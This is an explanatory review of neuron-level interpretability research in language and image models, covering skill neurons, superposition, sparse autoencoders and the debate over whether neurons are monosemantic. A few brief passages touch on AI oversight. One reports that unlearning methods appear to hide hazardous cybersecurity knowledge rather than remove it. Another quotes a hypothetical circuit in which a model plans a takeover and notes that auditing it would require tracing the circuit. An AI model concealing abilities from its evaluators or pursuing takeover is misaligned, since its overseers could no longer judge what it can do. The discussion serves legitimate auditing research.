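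Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in pre-training, the model's original training on general text, and that prompt tuning is mainly a way to observe them. This is convincing for two-label sentiment, since random, untrained prompts already give 77% or 78% accuracy and random models do far worse. It is less convincing for entailment. On MNLI, random prompts give 39.8%, only 6.5 points above guessing, and a prompt written by hand in ordinary words gives 40.5%. About 35 points of the accuracy appear only after tuning, which adjusted about 97,500 numbers in the soft prompts using more than 300,000 labeled sentence pairs. The model's parameters stayed frozen, so the ability to compare the sentences must come from them. But without the tuned prompts, the answer doesn't show up clearly in any one or two neurons.

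On tweets, random prompts give no better accuracy in RoBERTa than in the random model. The random model's 48.3% did not vary between trials, which suggests that its classifier always gave the most common label, so the skill neurons' 56.0% is a modest result.

Wang and colleagues give another argument that skill neurons originate in pre-training. They adapted RoBERTa to the tasks by two other methods, one that adds small trainable layers and one that trains only the model's bias terms. Disturbing the skill neurons they had found using soft prompts also hurt these models' performance, which supports the view that different ways of adapting the model use the same neurons.

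### Disturbing and isolating the neurons

To test whether the model depends on its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations, a milder intervention than setting them to zero. They started with the most predictive neurons and worked down the ranking. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. Because the experiment disturbed increasingly large shares of the model's neurons, it shows that predictive neurons matter more than others as a group, but it doesn't show that the model depends on the single top-ranked neuron.

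To test specificity, they compared the full predictivity rankings for different tasks and found clearly higher correlations between tasks of the same type. They also disturbed neurons in the order of one task's ranking and measured accuracy on another task. Accuracy on tweet sentiment fell much more with the rankings from the two film-review tasks than with those from entailment or topic tasks. The words that fill the blank can't explain this, because all the two-label tasks use "Positive" and "Negative" and the three-label tasks add "Neutral". The overlap between tasks also shrinks from the lower layers to the upper ones, so the lower layers hold neurons that help with many tasks. This is decent evidence that the neurons are specific to a type of task, and it agrees with Li and Subramani's later finding that circuits of neurons are much more specific than circuits of whole components.

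The closest test of whether skill neurons are sufficient for a task is an experiment meant to make the model faster. In the top nine layers, Wang and colleagues kept only the 2% of neurons that were most predictive for a task, fixed the rest at their baselines, and then tuned the prompts on the reduced model. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2, from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI and from 85.7% to 81.0% on QNLI. If the 2% applies to those nine layers, about 550 neurons remained active there, alongside every attention head and the three lowest layers. A small share of neurons was therefore nearly enough for sentiment and somewhat less adequate for entailment. However, Wang and colleagues give no figures for a random 2%, and new soft prompts might partly make up for the loss of almost any neurons, so the experiment doesn't prove that skill neurons in particular are responsible.

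A skill neuron could also predict sentiment by detecting words such as "dreadful", without representing the sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues listed the words most closely associated with the top SST-2 neuron, by comparing word vectors with the neuron's weights and by averaging its activation over each word, and judged that the words convey no sentiment. But the words least similar to the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all of which a critic might well use in a bad review. Those with the lowest average activation include "repression", "illegal" and "refuse". The highest-ranked words, such as "village" and "starters", look random. The neuron seems likely to be somewhat sensitive to negative words, though that can't explain an accuracy above 90%.

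They also checked whether the neurons only prepare the output of particular words. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words and tuned again, the ranking of neurons stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.87. The neurons therefore respond to something about the input, regardless of which word the model has to produce. All of these results come from classification tasks on one English-language model with about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

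### Measuring a neuron by its effect on the answer

Knowing that a neuron's activation predicts sentiment or entailment doesn't tell us how it affects the model's output. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured that effect directly in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. They gave seven models, from BERT-base to Llama2-70B, prompts that required a fact, such as the capital of Japan. They shifted one neuron's activation up and down in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct word.

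For most sampled neurons, the change in probability was nearly linear for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In six of the seven models, between 92% and 97% of the neurons had a correlation of at least 0.95 between the shift and the change in probability, compared with 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope of the line is the neuron's empirical gradient. If a shift of 2 raises the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.600 to 0.604, the gradient is 0.002. About half the gradients were positive and half negative.

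Measuring one slope takes around 100 runs of the model, which is hopeless for the 352,256 neurons of Llama2-7B. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate all the slopes from the ordinary gradient, which software can compute for every neuron in one backward pass:

estimated slope = computed gradient × sign of the activation

They adopted the sign correction because the computed gradient had nearly the right size but often the wrong sign. This is puzzling, since the gradient should equal the slope for a small shift. The estimate's correlation with the measured slopes is almost 1 in BERT-base and Llama2-70B, but 0.81 in Llama2-7B and 0.59 in Qwen2.5-7B.

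Effects from different neurons roughly add up. Even when Zhao and colleagues shifted 4,096 neurons at once, their predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.7 or higher in both models they tested. Each neuron does very little by itself in a large model. In Llama2-7B, the probability changed appreciably only when they shifted more than about a thousand neurons. Control over the answer is therefore spread across nearly all the neurons rather than concentrated in a few.

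#### How many neurons each skill takes

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether these gradients could predict correct answers on 22 multiple-choice tasks. For every candidate answer, they estimated each neuron's gradient towards that answer's token. They looked for neurons whose gradient was consistently highest or lowest for the correct answer, and took a majority vote over the best ones. They tried groups of 1 to 8,192 neurons, in powers of two, and kept the size that did best on validation data. In Llama2-7B, the selected sizes fell into three bands.

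| Neurons at best accuracy | Tasks in the band, among others |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Toxic comments, language identification, checking factual claims |
| 16 to 256 | Sentiment (IMDB), entailment (MNLI), paraphrases, grammatical errors |
| 512 to 8,192 | News topics, commonsense questions, recall of facts |

Sentiment and entailment fall into the same band, so this measure gives no evidence that entailment takes more neurons. But the bands are a poor guide to how much of a model an ability needs, because they give the size at which accuracy peaked, and a much smaller group might have been nearly as accurate. They also depend on the type of probe. News topics took at least 512 neurons here, although a single activation in the much smaller RoBERTa separated two topics with 98.9% accuracy. With Llama2-7B, a probe on activations in the style of Wang and colleagues scored 85% on news topics, while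 the gradient probe scored 70%. On commonsense questions and factual recall, the gradient probe scored 2 or 3 points higher than the activation probe.

A gradient also isn't a property of one neuron in the way an activation is. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, with probabilities P(yes) and P(no), and D is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", then

slope of P(yes) = P(yes) × P(no) × slope of D

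The slope of P(no) is the same with the sign reversed, because the two probabilities add up to one. In a test on paraphrases, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.9996 between the two. The slope of D depends on how every later layer would respond to a change in the neuron, which varies with the text. A gradient probe therefore draws on a large part of the model's computation, even when it uses a single neuron's gradient.

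This probably helps to explain their result on substitutes. They ranked all of Llama2-7B's neurons for a task and built probes from successive groups of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups beat random guessing. Zhao and colleagues infer that skills are widely distributed and that many neurons can substitute for one another. The effect may arise partly because all the gradients pass through the same later layers. Changing the instructions or the examples in the prompt barely affected the best neurons, but changing the answer tokens did. Wang and colleagues found the reverse for activations. The difference makes sense if activations mostly reflect the input while gradients reflect what would make particular output words more likely.

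The paraphrase task, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, also shows that neurons can carry information that the model's answers don't reflect. A probe on Llama3.1-8B's neuron activations scored 86.0%, while the model's answers were right 50.0% of the time. The two labels were equally common, so always giving the same answer would also score 50.0%.

### Neurons as detectors without training

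Probes and prompt tuning both use labeled examples, so it is always unclear how much of the result comes from the labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested neurons in open-weight models without any training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons by meaning, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of it, and a readout of what its output vector contributes. Shone and Dunlap then used the neuron's activation as a detector and steered the model with the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

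The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Harmful text is a different target from sentiment or entailment, but the result strengthens the case for predictive neurons because these were picked for their meaning, not by searching millions of candidates for one that matched the labels. The shortfall against trained classifiers suggests that a gap as small as Radford and colleagues' 0.58 points is not typical.

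A neuron that works well for detection and steering isn't necessarily indispensable. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In Part 2, most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so inferring a model's abilities from its answers can be misleading.

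### Computing the answer or passing it on

The evidence for single neurons is strongest on prediction and weakens quickly for the other claims.

| Study | Predicts | Needed | Enough | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues, with Donnelly and Roegiest | Yes, for sentiment | Not by a classifier; open for the network | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, though entailment takes two neurons and tuned prompts | Yes, as a large group | Partly, for 2% of neurons in nine layers | Yes, for types of task |
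| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, mostly in groups and from gradients | Unlikely, given the substitutes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shone and Dunlap | Yes, for harmful text | Not singly, for facts | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

A neuron that predicts the answer might compute it or only pass on what earlier layers computed. A single neuron in RoBERTa can compute little, because its activation depends on one weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. For sentiment, though, one weighted sum can be most of the computation needed. If attention heads have gathered evidence from the words of a review into one stream, a neuron could add it up and approximate the review's overall sentiment, much as the phrase-counting classifier does on IMDB. The sentiment neuron of 2017 looks like a stored running total of this kind, which the network updates as it processes text and uses when it generates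 text.

Entailment doesn't reduce to such a sum. Some pairs can be labeled from a single word, such as a "not" in the second sentence, but the label generally depends on how the two sentences relate to each other. Entailment is closer to the earlier example of neurons A and B, which no single cut-off on a weighted sum can solve. The activations of two neurons are enough to label 74.7% of MNLI pairs correctly, probably because attention heads and earlier neurons have already done most of the comparison, and its result can be extracted from the stream with one weighted sum.

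Two of Wang and colleagues' observations fit this account. Skill neurons are more task-specific in the higher layers, after most of the processing. Measuring activations at the soft prompts also revealed highly predictive neurons, which older methods rarely found by measuring at the input words. Training had shaped those prompts to help the model produce the label, so a finished answer would plausibly be represented there.

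One could test this directly by finding the first layer at which a probe on the whole residual stream can read the label, and comparing it with the layer of the best skill neuron. If the probe succeeds several layers earlier, the neuron is passing the answer on. Removing earlier components one at a time, and checking which removals stop the skill neuron from distinguishing the labels, would then show where the model computes the answer. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment. A neuron that only passes the answer on may still be useful to a monitor that needs to read the answer, but someone who wants to remove the ability would have to look at earlier components.

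## Whether a single neuron has a single job

A neuron that separates good film reviews from bad ones may do something different when the model reads a recipe or code. The experiments on sentiment and entailment couldn't reveal this, because they recorded activations only on examples from a few tasks. Researchers who looked at what neurons respond to across all kinds of images or text often found neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They call these neurons polysemantic, and they call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one thing.

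The best-known neuron with more than one job is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, described how this neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Such a neuron makes the network harder to interpret or edit, because its activation alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat, and removing it to make the network forget cats could also affect how the network recognizes cars.

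Neurons in language models looked less likely to have a single job. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a rater scored that model's neurons out of 14 for interpretability, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an automated project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Many researchers stopped using the neuron as their unit of analysis.

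### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation for these mixtures was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) starts with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. A layer of 3,072 neurons could then represent at most 3,072 features. It can represent more if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, instead of a single neuron.

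Suppose a model has to track five topics with two neurons, A and B, whose activations can be positive or negative. It gives the topics five evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon seen from its centre.

| Topic | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rain | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| French | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tax | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Bread | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later component reads off a topic by multiplying the two activations by that topic's pair of numbers and adding the results. If a text is only about chess, A is 1 and B is 0. The score for chess is then 1, the scores for rain and bread are 0.31, and those for French and tax are −0.81, so a cut-off of 0.5 picks out only chess. The same method works for the other topics, so two neurons can hold five features. But both neurons are polysemantic. A, for example, has a positive activation for the unrelated topics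 of chess, rain and bread.

The scheme can fail when topics occur together. For a French text about chess, the two rows add up to A = 0.19 and B = 0.59. Chess and French both score 0.19 and rain scores 0.62, so only rain passes the cut-off, although it isn't in the text. Five of the ten possible pairs cause this kind of error. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely present, because they seldom occur together. If each topic appears independently in 1 text in 100, only about 2% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, 81% of all texts contain more than one.

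Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network stored more than 30 of them, some arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition can happen, but it doesn't necessarily explain why a particular neuron responds to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this mixed response from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. For example, two neurons might represent just two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron and the features don't interfere with each other.

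### Sparse autoencoders and the size of a feature

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing beforehand what they are. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of them from the model's activations alone. Given a vector of activations x, it computes

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the activation of one feature, and each column of the matrix D is the direction of that feature, with its length fixed at 1. The columns together make up the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this sum as small as possible:

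|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalizes a poor copy of x. The second penalizes the total activation, which keeps most features at zero for any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A sparse autoencoder with five features could recover the five topics from enough activations of the two neurons above. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used the method this way on language models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* used it on the one-layer transformer, where the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

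A network has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and that choice affects what counts as one feature. A small dictionary for the one-layer transformer had a single feature for base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate features for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

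Some splits reveal real distinctions, but the penalty can also produce features that the model itself doesn't use as units. Suppose a model represents "brown" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the text mentions a brown dog. With a separate feature for each, the sparse autoencoder needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "brown dog" feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector equally well with one activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty by about 30%. If the dictionary has spare features and brown dogs come up often enough, training will favour the compound feature.

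Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for both effects in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, which would have to be complete and atomic, meaning that no unit could be divided further.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations, so they held information that its dictionary lacked. Others could replace corresponding features that the smaller dictionary already had. To test whether features were atomic, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions, the columns of D. It rewrote many of them as sums of simpler directions. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The simpler directions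 often resembled features from a smaller dictionary. Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and large ones contained features that could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues suggested choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for canonical units by other methods.

The copies also lose information that the model uses to make predictions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) uses scaling laws to express the size of this loss. When researchers replaced the residual stream at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's copy of it, the model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Sparse autoencoders have improved since, but Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how confidence in them faded during 2024 and 2025, partly because different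 teams got different dictionaries from the same model.

### Related offshoots or unrelated mixtures

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, started the OpenAI project on GPT-2 XL, and helped turn the field away from neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field should return to them, contending that most apparent mixtures are groups of related things whose connection earlier researchers missed.

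The cat-and-car neuron is one of the essay's main examples. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Unlike "cats and cars", this description also covers the neuron's responses to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table. Round shapes inhibit the neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

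Cammarata calls the process behind such groups recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might well call it an arbitrary mixture. In another model, a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" also fired on web addresses encoded in base64, which contained words with "pr" once decoded.

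If superposition is right, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated features into each one. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks instead represented broader categories, such as cars of many kinds, as recursive generalization predicts. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. Changing the architecture while keeping the model size and training data the same raised the share to between 99% and 100%. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the original layer hard to interpret. However, it comes from an image network, which has far fewer concepts to represent than a large language model.

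Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with gated neurons, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles because they push the residual stream in opposite directions. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

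Each neuron has two poles, so 90% of poles having one main job doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have a single job. If the poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could be different.

The comparison with the 1.7% from 2023 is also imperfect, because both the model and the methods changed. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about 4 points either way. Because the model is the same, nearly all of the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools or a more generous standard, but we can't tell from the two figures how much comes from each.

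Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and considers several of its examples still polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The essay partly supports this objection. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Anyone who wants to know what the neuron has learned can reasonably treat these responses as part of one job, but they would cause false alarms in a monitor meant to detect only the *Titanic*. People are also good at finding connections after the fact.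 One could test for this by mixing examples from two unrelated neurons, presenting them as one neuron's, and counting how often the same judge still finds a common theme.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* helps explain why this disagreement is so hard to settle. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has behaviour that a short description covers, has a single causal role, or can't be split any further. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, probably fires on a coherent set of inputs but doesn't reliably detect the ship. The paper argues that only causal role and indivisibility, at a chosen level of detail, define monosemanticity. A list of the inputs a neuron responds to can therefore suggest, but not establish, that it has one job.

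### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron may respond to different things because the model needs the same output in each case. Shone and Dunlap therefore studied what each neuron contributes by interpreting its fixed output vector, rather than starting with the texts that activate it.

They did this with a J-lens, a technique related to the one that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how to compute it. One nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer's stream moves, and averages the response over many texts and positions. The result is a matrix J for that layer. If v is a neuron's output vector and U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token, then

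effect on token scores ≈ U × J × v

The neuron typically makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely when its activation is positive, and the lowest-scoring tokens more likely when its activation is negative.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs. It is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

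Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare, since an output that means "John" in one layer is likely to mean much the same in another.

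The 1% figure is lower than Cammarata's share of poles with two jobs or no known job, but it measures something different. A neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated reasons counts as contributing one concept. So does a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because it never adds both at once. The J-lens expresses every contribution as words, so it would probably miss part of a neuron's job if the neuron's output changed what a later attention head attends to without favouring any particular word. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons routinely mix arbitrary concepts, because their output vectors should then be mixtures too.

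### How much of a neuron's activity matters

A neuron can seem to have a single job if a researcher looks only at its strong activations, which are the easiest to interpret. Anthropic ran into this problem in an earlier attempt to design more interpretable neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes the researchers as suspecting that part of their design let superposition through in the model's smaller activations.

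*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests how much a model needs these activations. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router selects experts with a total of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. The paper also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd. A description that covers only these extremes therefore captures much of what a neuron does for the model.

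Tigges and colleagues call the effect on the model's capabilities modest, but a small percentage change in loss can correspond to a large difference between models. In the first section's example scaling law, which has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.34, a model with ten billion parameters has a loss of 1.88. Raising that loss by 2.9% gives 1.94, which the formula predicts for a model with 4.6 billion parameters. By this estimate, removing the weak activations does as much damage as cutting the number of parameters by more than half. The example isn't fitted to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the true equivalent could be quite different, but the weak activations are clearly not just noise.

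inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and pointed out a limit of the original one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that runs for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Dense models, which have no experts, can need considerably more. Within the same limit, the Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token.

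Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router sends each expert only some of the tokens, which gives its neurons a narrower range of things to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's sorting. It is unknown whether this holds for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

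### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues identified a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use the result. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. A neuron that fires on very different texts can have one mode if it takes part in the same computation each time. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) had similarly split polysemantic neurons in image networks into several "virtual" neurons, according to the circuits behind their activations.

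Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations have only a few functions, which a short description can cover. This claim is more cautious than "already clean", and Nanda's objection about single meanings applies less to it.

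AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions. In the detection test, a judge model read a neuron's description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The simulation test used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with the predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. For example, if switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this was recoverable, the predictions would recover about 0.006. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

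The success with written text is particularly convincing, because a vague description would give an agent little idea of what to write. The 95% is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because a passage about Utah would be a harder test for a Colorado neuron than a random passage. Also, when a neuron fires rarely, false positives can outnumber correct detections. Suppose it fires in 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be ones where the neuron fired.

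The simulation test also leaves 27% of the recoverable damage unexplained, even though it covers only strong activations. This is relevant to Nanda's other objection, reported in Hindustan Times, that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives earlier evidence of incompleteness from AlexNet, an image network from 2012. It found that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. AlexNet is a very old network, so this is weak evidence about current language models.

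Completeness matters most for rare and unexpected behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems before they occur in use. A description based on ordinary text, even 10 billion tokens of it, can predict a neuron's activity on ordinary text very well and still miss what the neuron does in situations the text never includes.

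### Describable jobs and abilities

A neuron can have a job that is easy to describe without carrying an ability. In the earlier example of neurons A and B, one could detect whether the first of two sentences mentions a crowd, and the other whether the second does. These descriptions would pass every test, but neither neuron predicts the answer by itself, because the answer depends on comparing the two sentences.

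An ability can also show up in a neuron that has no obvious job. For example, many of the words associated with Wang and colleagues' best RoBERTa neuron for film-review sentences looked random. Modern tools might find a good description of that neuron, but it is just as predictive without one. The share of neurons with one describable job is therefore a poor guide to the share of abilities that a single neuron can carry.

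A model's recall of a fact can depend on many neurons even when the individual neurons are interpretable. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons that had to change before a model got a fact wrong, and found that they generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone could understand what each neuron contributed without finding one that holds the fact.

The Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters needs about 286,000 neurons in total on each token to stay within the 2.9% limit of inneratom-ai. A person reading one description every ten seconds would need 33 days without a break to cover a single token. AI agents can read much faster, but they would also have to work out what the neurons do together. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with a representation of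 socks. Accurate descriptions of the neuron and the sock representation would not reveal the plan. An auditor would have to trace the circuit that connects them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

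## Abilities carried by groups of neurons

Nobody can test every possible group of neurons, so researchers need a rule for choosing which groups to study. Some researchers group neurons that are active on the same inputs. Others trace the neurons across many layers that contribute to one kind of answer. Still others look for the smallest set of weights (parameters that multiply a component's inputs) they can change to make a model good at a task. These rules can identify quite different parts of a model for the same ability.

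### Neurons that fire together

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether neurons with similar functions sit in the same groups. They studied two older models: Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts in every second layer, and T5, which has no experts. For T5, they used a method called MoEfication, which divides each feed-forward layer into groups based on correlations among neurons, so neurons that tend to be active together should end up in the same group. This only labels the neurons. It doesn't change the model, and every neuron still runs for every token.

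They tested 576 yes-or-no distinctions, of three kinds.

| Kind of function | Distinctions | What the neuron has to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 529 | Two senses of the same word |
| Knowledge | 39 | True facts and versions with a random wrong name |
| Task | 8 | The labels of tasks such as sentiment, entailment and paraphrase |

To score a neuron's predictivity, Zhang and colleagues ranked the sentences by the neuron's highest activation on any word and calculated average precision. For each positive sentence, this measure finds the share of positives among the sentences ranked at or above it, then averages those shares. If there are three positive sentences and they rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92.

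For each distinction, Zhang and colleagues marked the best 1% of neurons in every layer and counted how many fell in each group. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in 16 groups of 200. The best 1% is 32 neurons, so each group would have an average of two by chance, or 16 over the eight task distinctions. A group with a total of 50 would have about three times as many as expected. They called a group functional if its total was significantly higher than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

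| Share of groups that are functional | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, groups from MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |

A quarter of T5's random groups pass the semantic test, because it treats the 529 distinctions as independent when the same neurons are often good at many of them. A random group that happens to contain a few such neurons gets credit for them repeatedly. The semantic result is therefore only modestly better than chance grouping. The task result is much stronger, since T5's real groups pass 17 times as often as random ones.

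To test whether T5 needs these groups, Zhang and colleagues divided each layer into 96 smaller groups and ranked them by their predictivity on four tasks. They then added random noise to the top groups in the last four layers. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of all groups, cut average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also disturbed equal numbers of individually chosen neurons, taking those with the highest predictivity on the same four tasks. When more than 6% of neurons were disturbed, disturbing whole groups did more damage, even though a group contains some less predictive neurons. They infer that the neurons in a group cooperate. This is plausible, but their comparison did not include randomly chosen groups, and adding noise to any set of neurons that normally fire together might be unusually disruptive,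 whatever the set does. Disturbing the groups also harmed performance on five tasks that were not used to choose them, including entailment, so the groups seem to support classification in general rather than one ability.

The researchers then trained both models from scratch and compared the rankings of groups and individual neurons at successive points in training. The group rankings were nearly stable after about 15% of training, with a correlation of 0.9 from one saved copy to the next. The rankings of individual neurons took about 75% of training to become that stable. Averaging over many neurons would make a group's score steadier anyway, but random groups also stabilized later than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first divides functions roughly among groups and then determines what each neuron does. For T5, they used groups identified at the end of training,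 which may exaggerate the result. Switch Transformer's experts were defined from the start, and their rankings also stabilized before those of individual neurons.

### What experts specialize in

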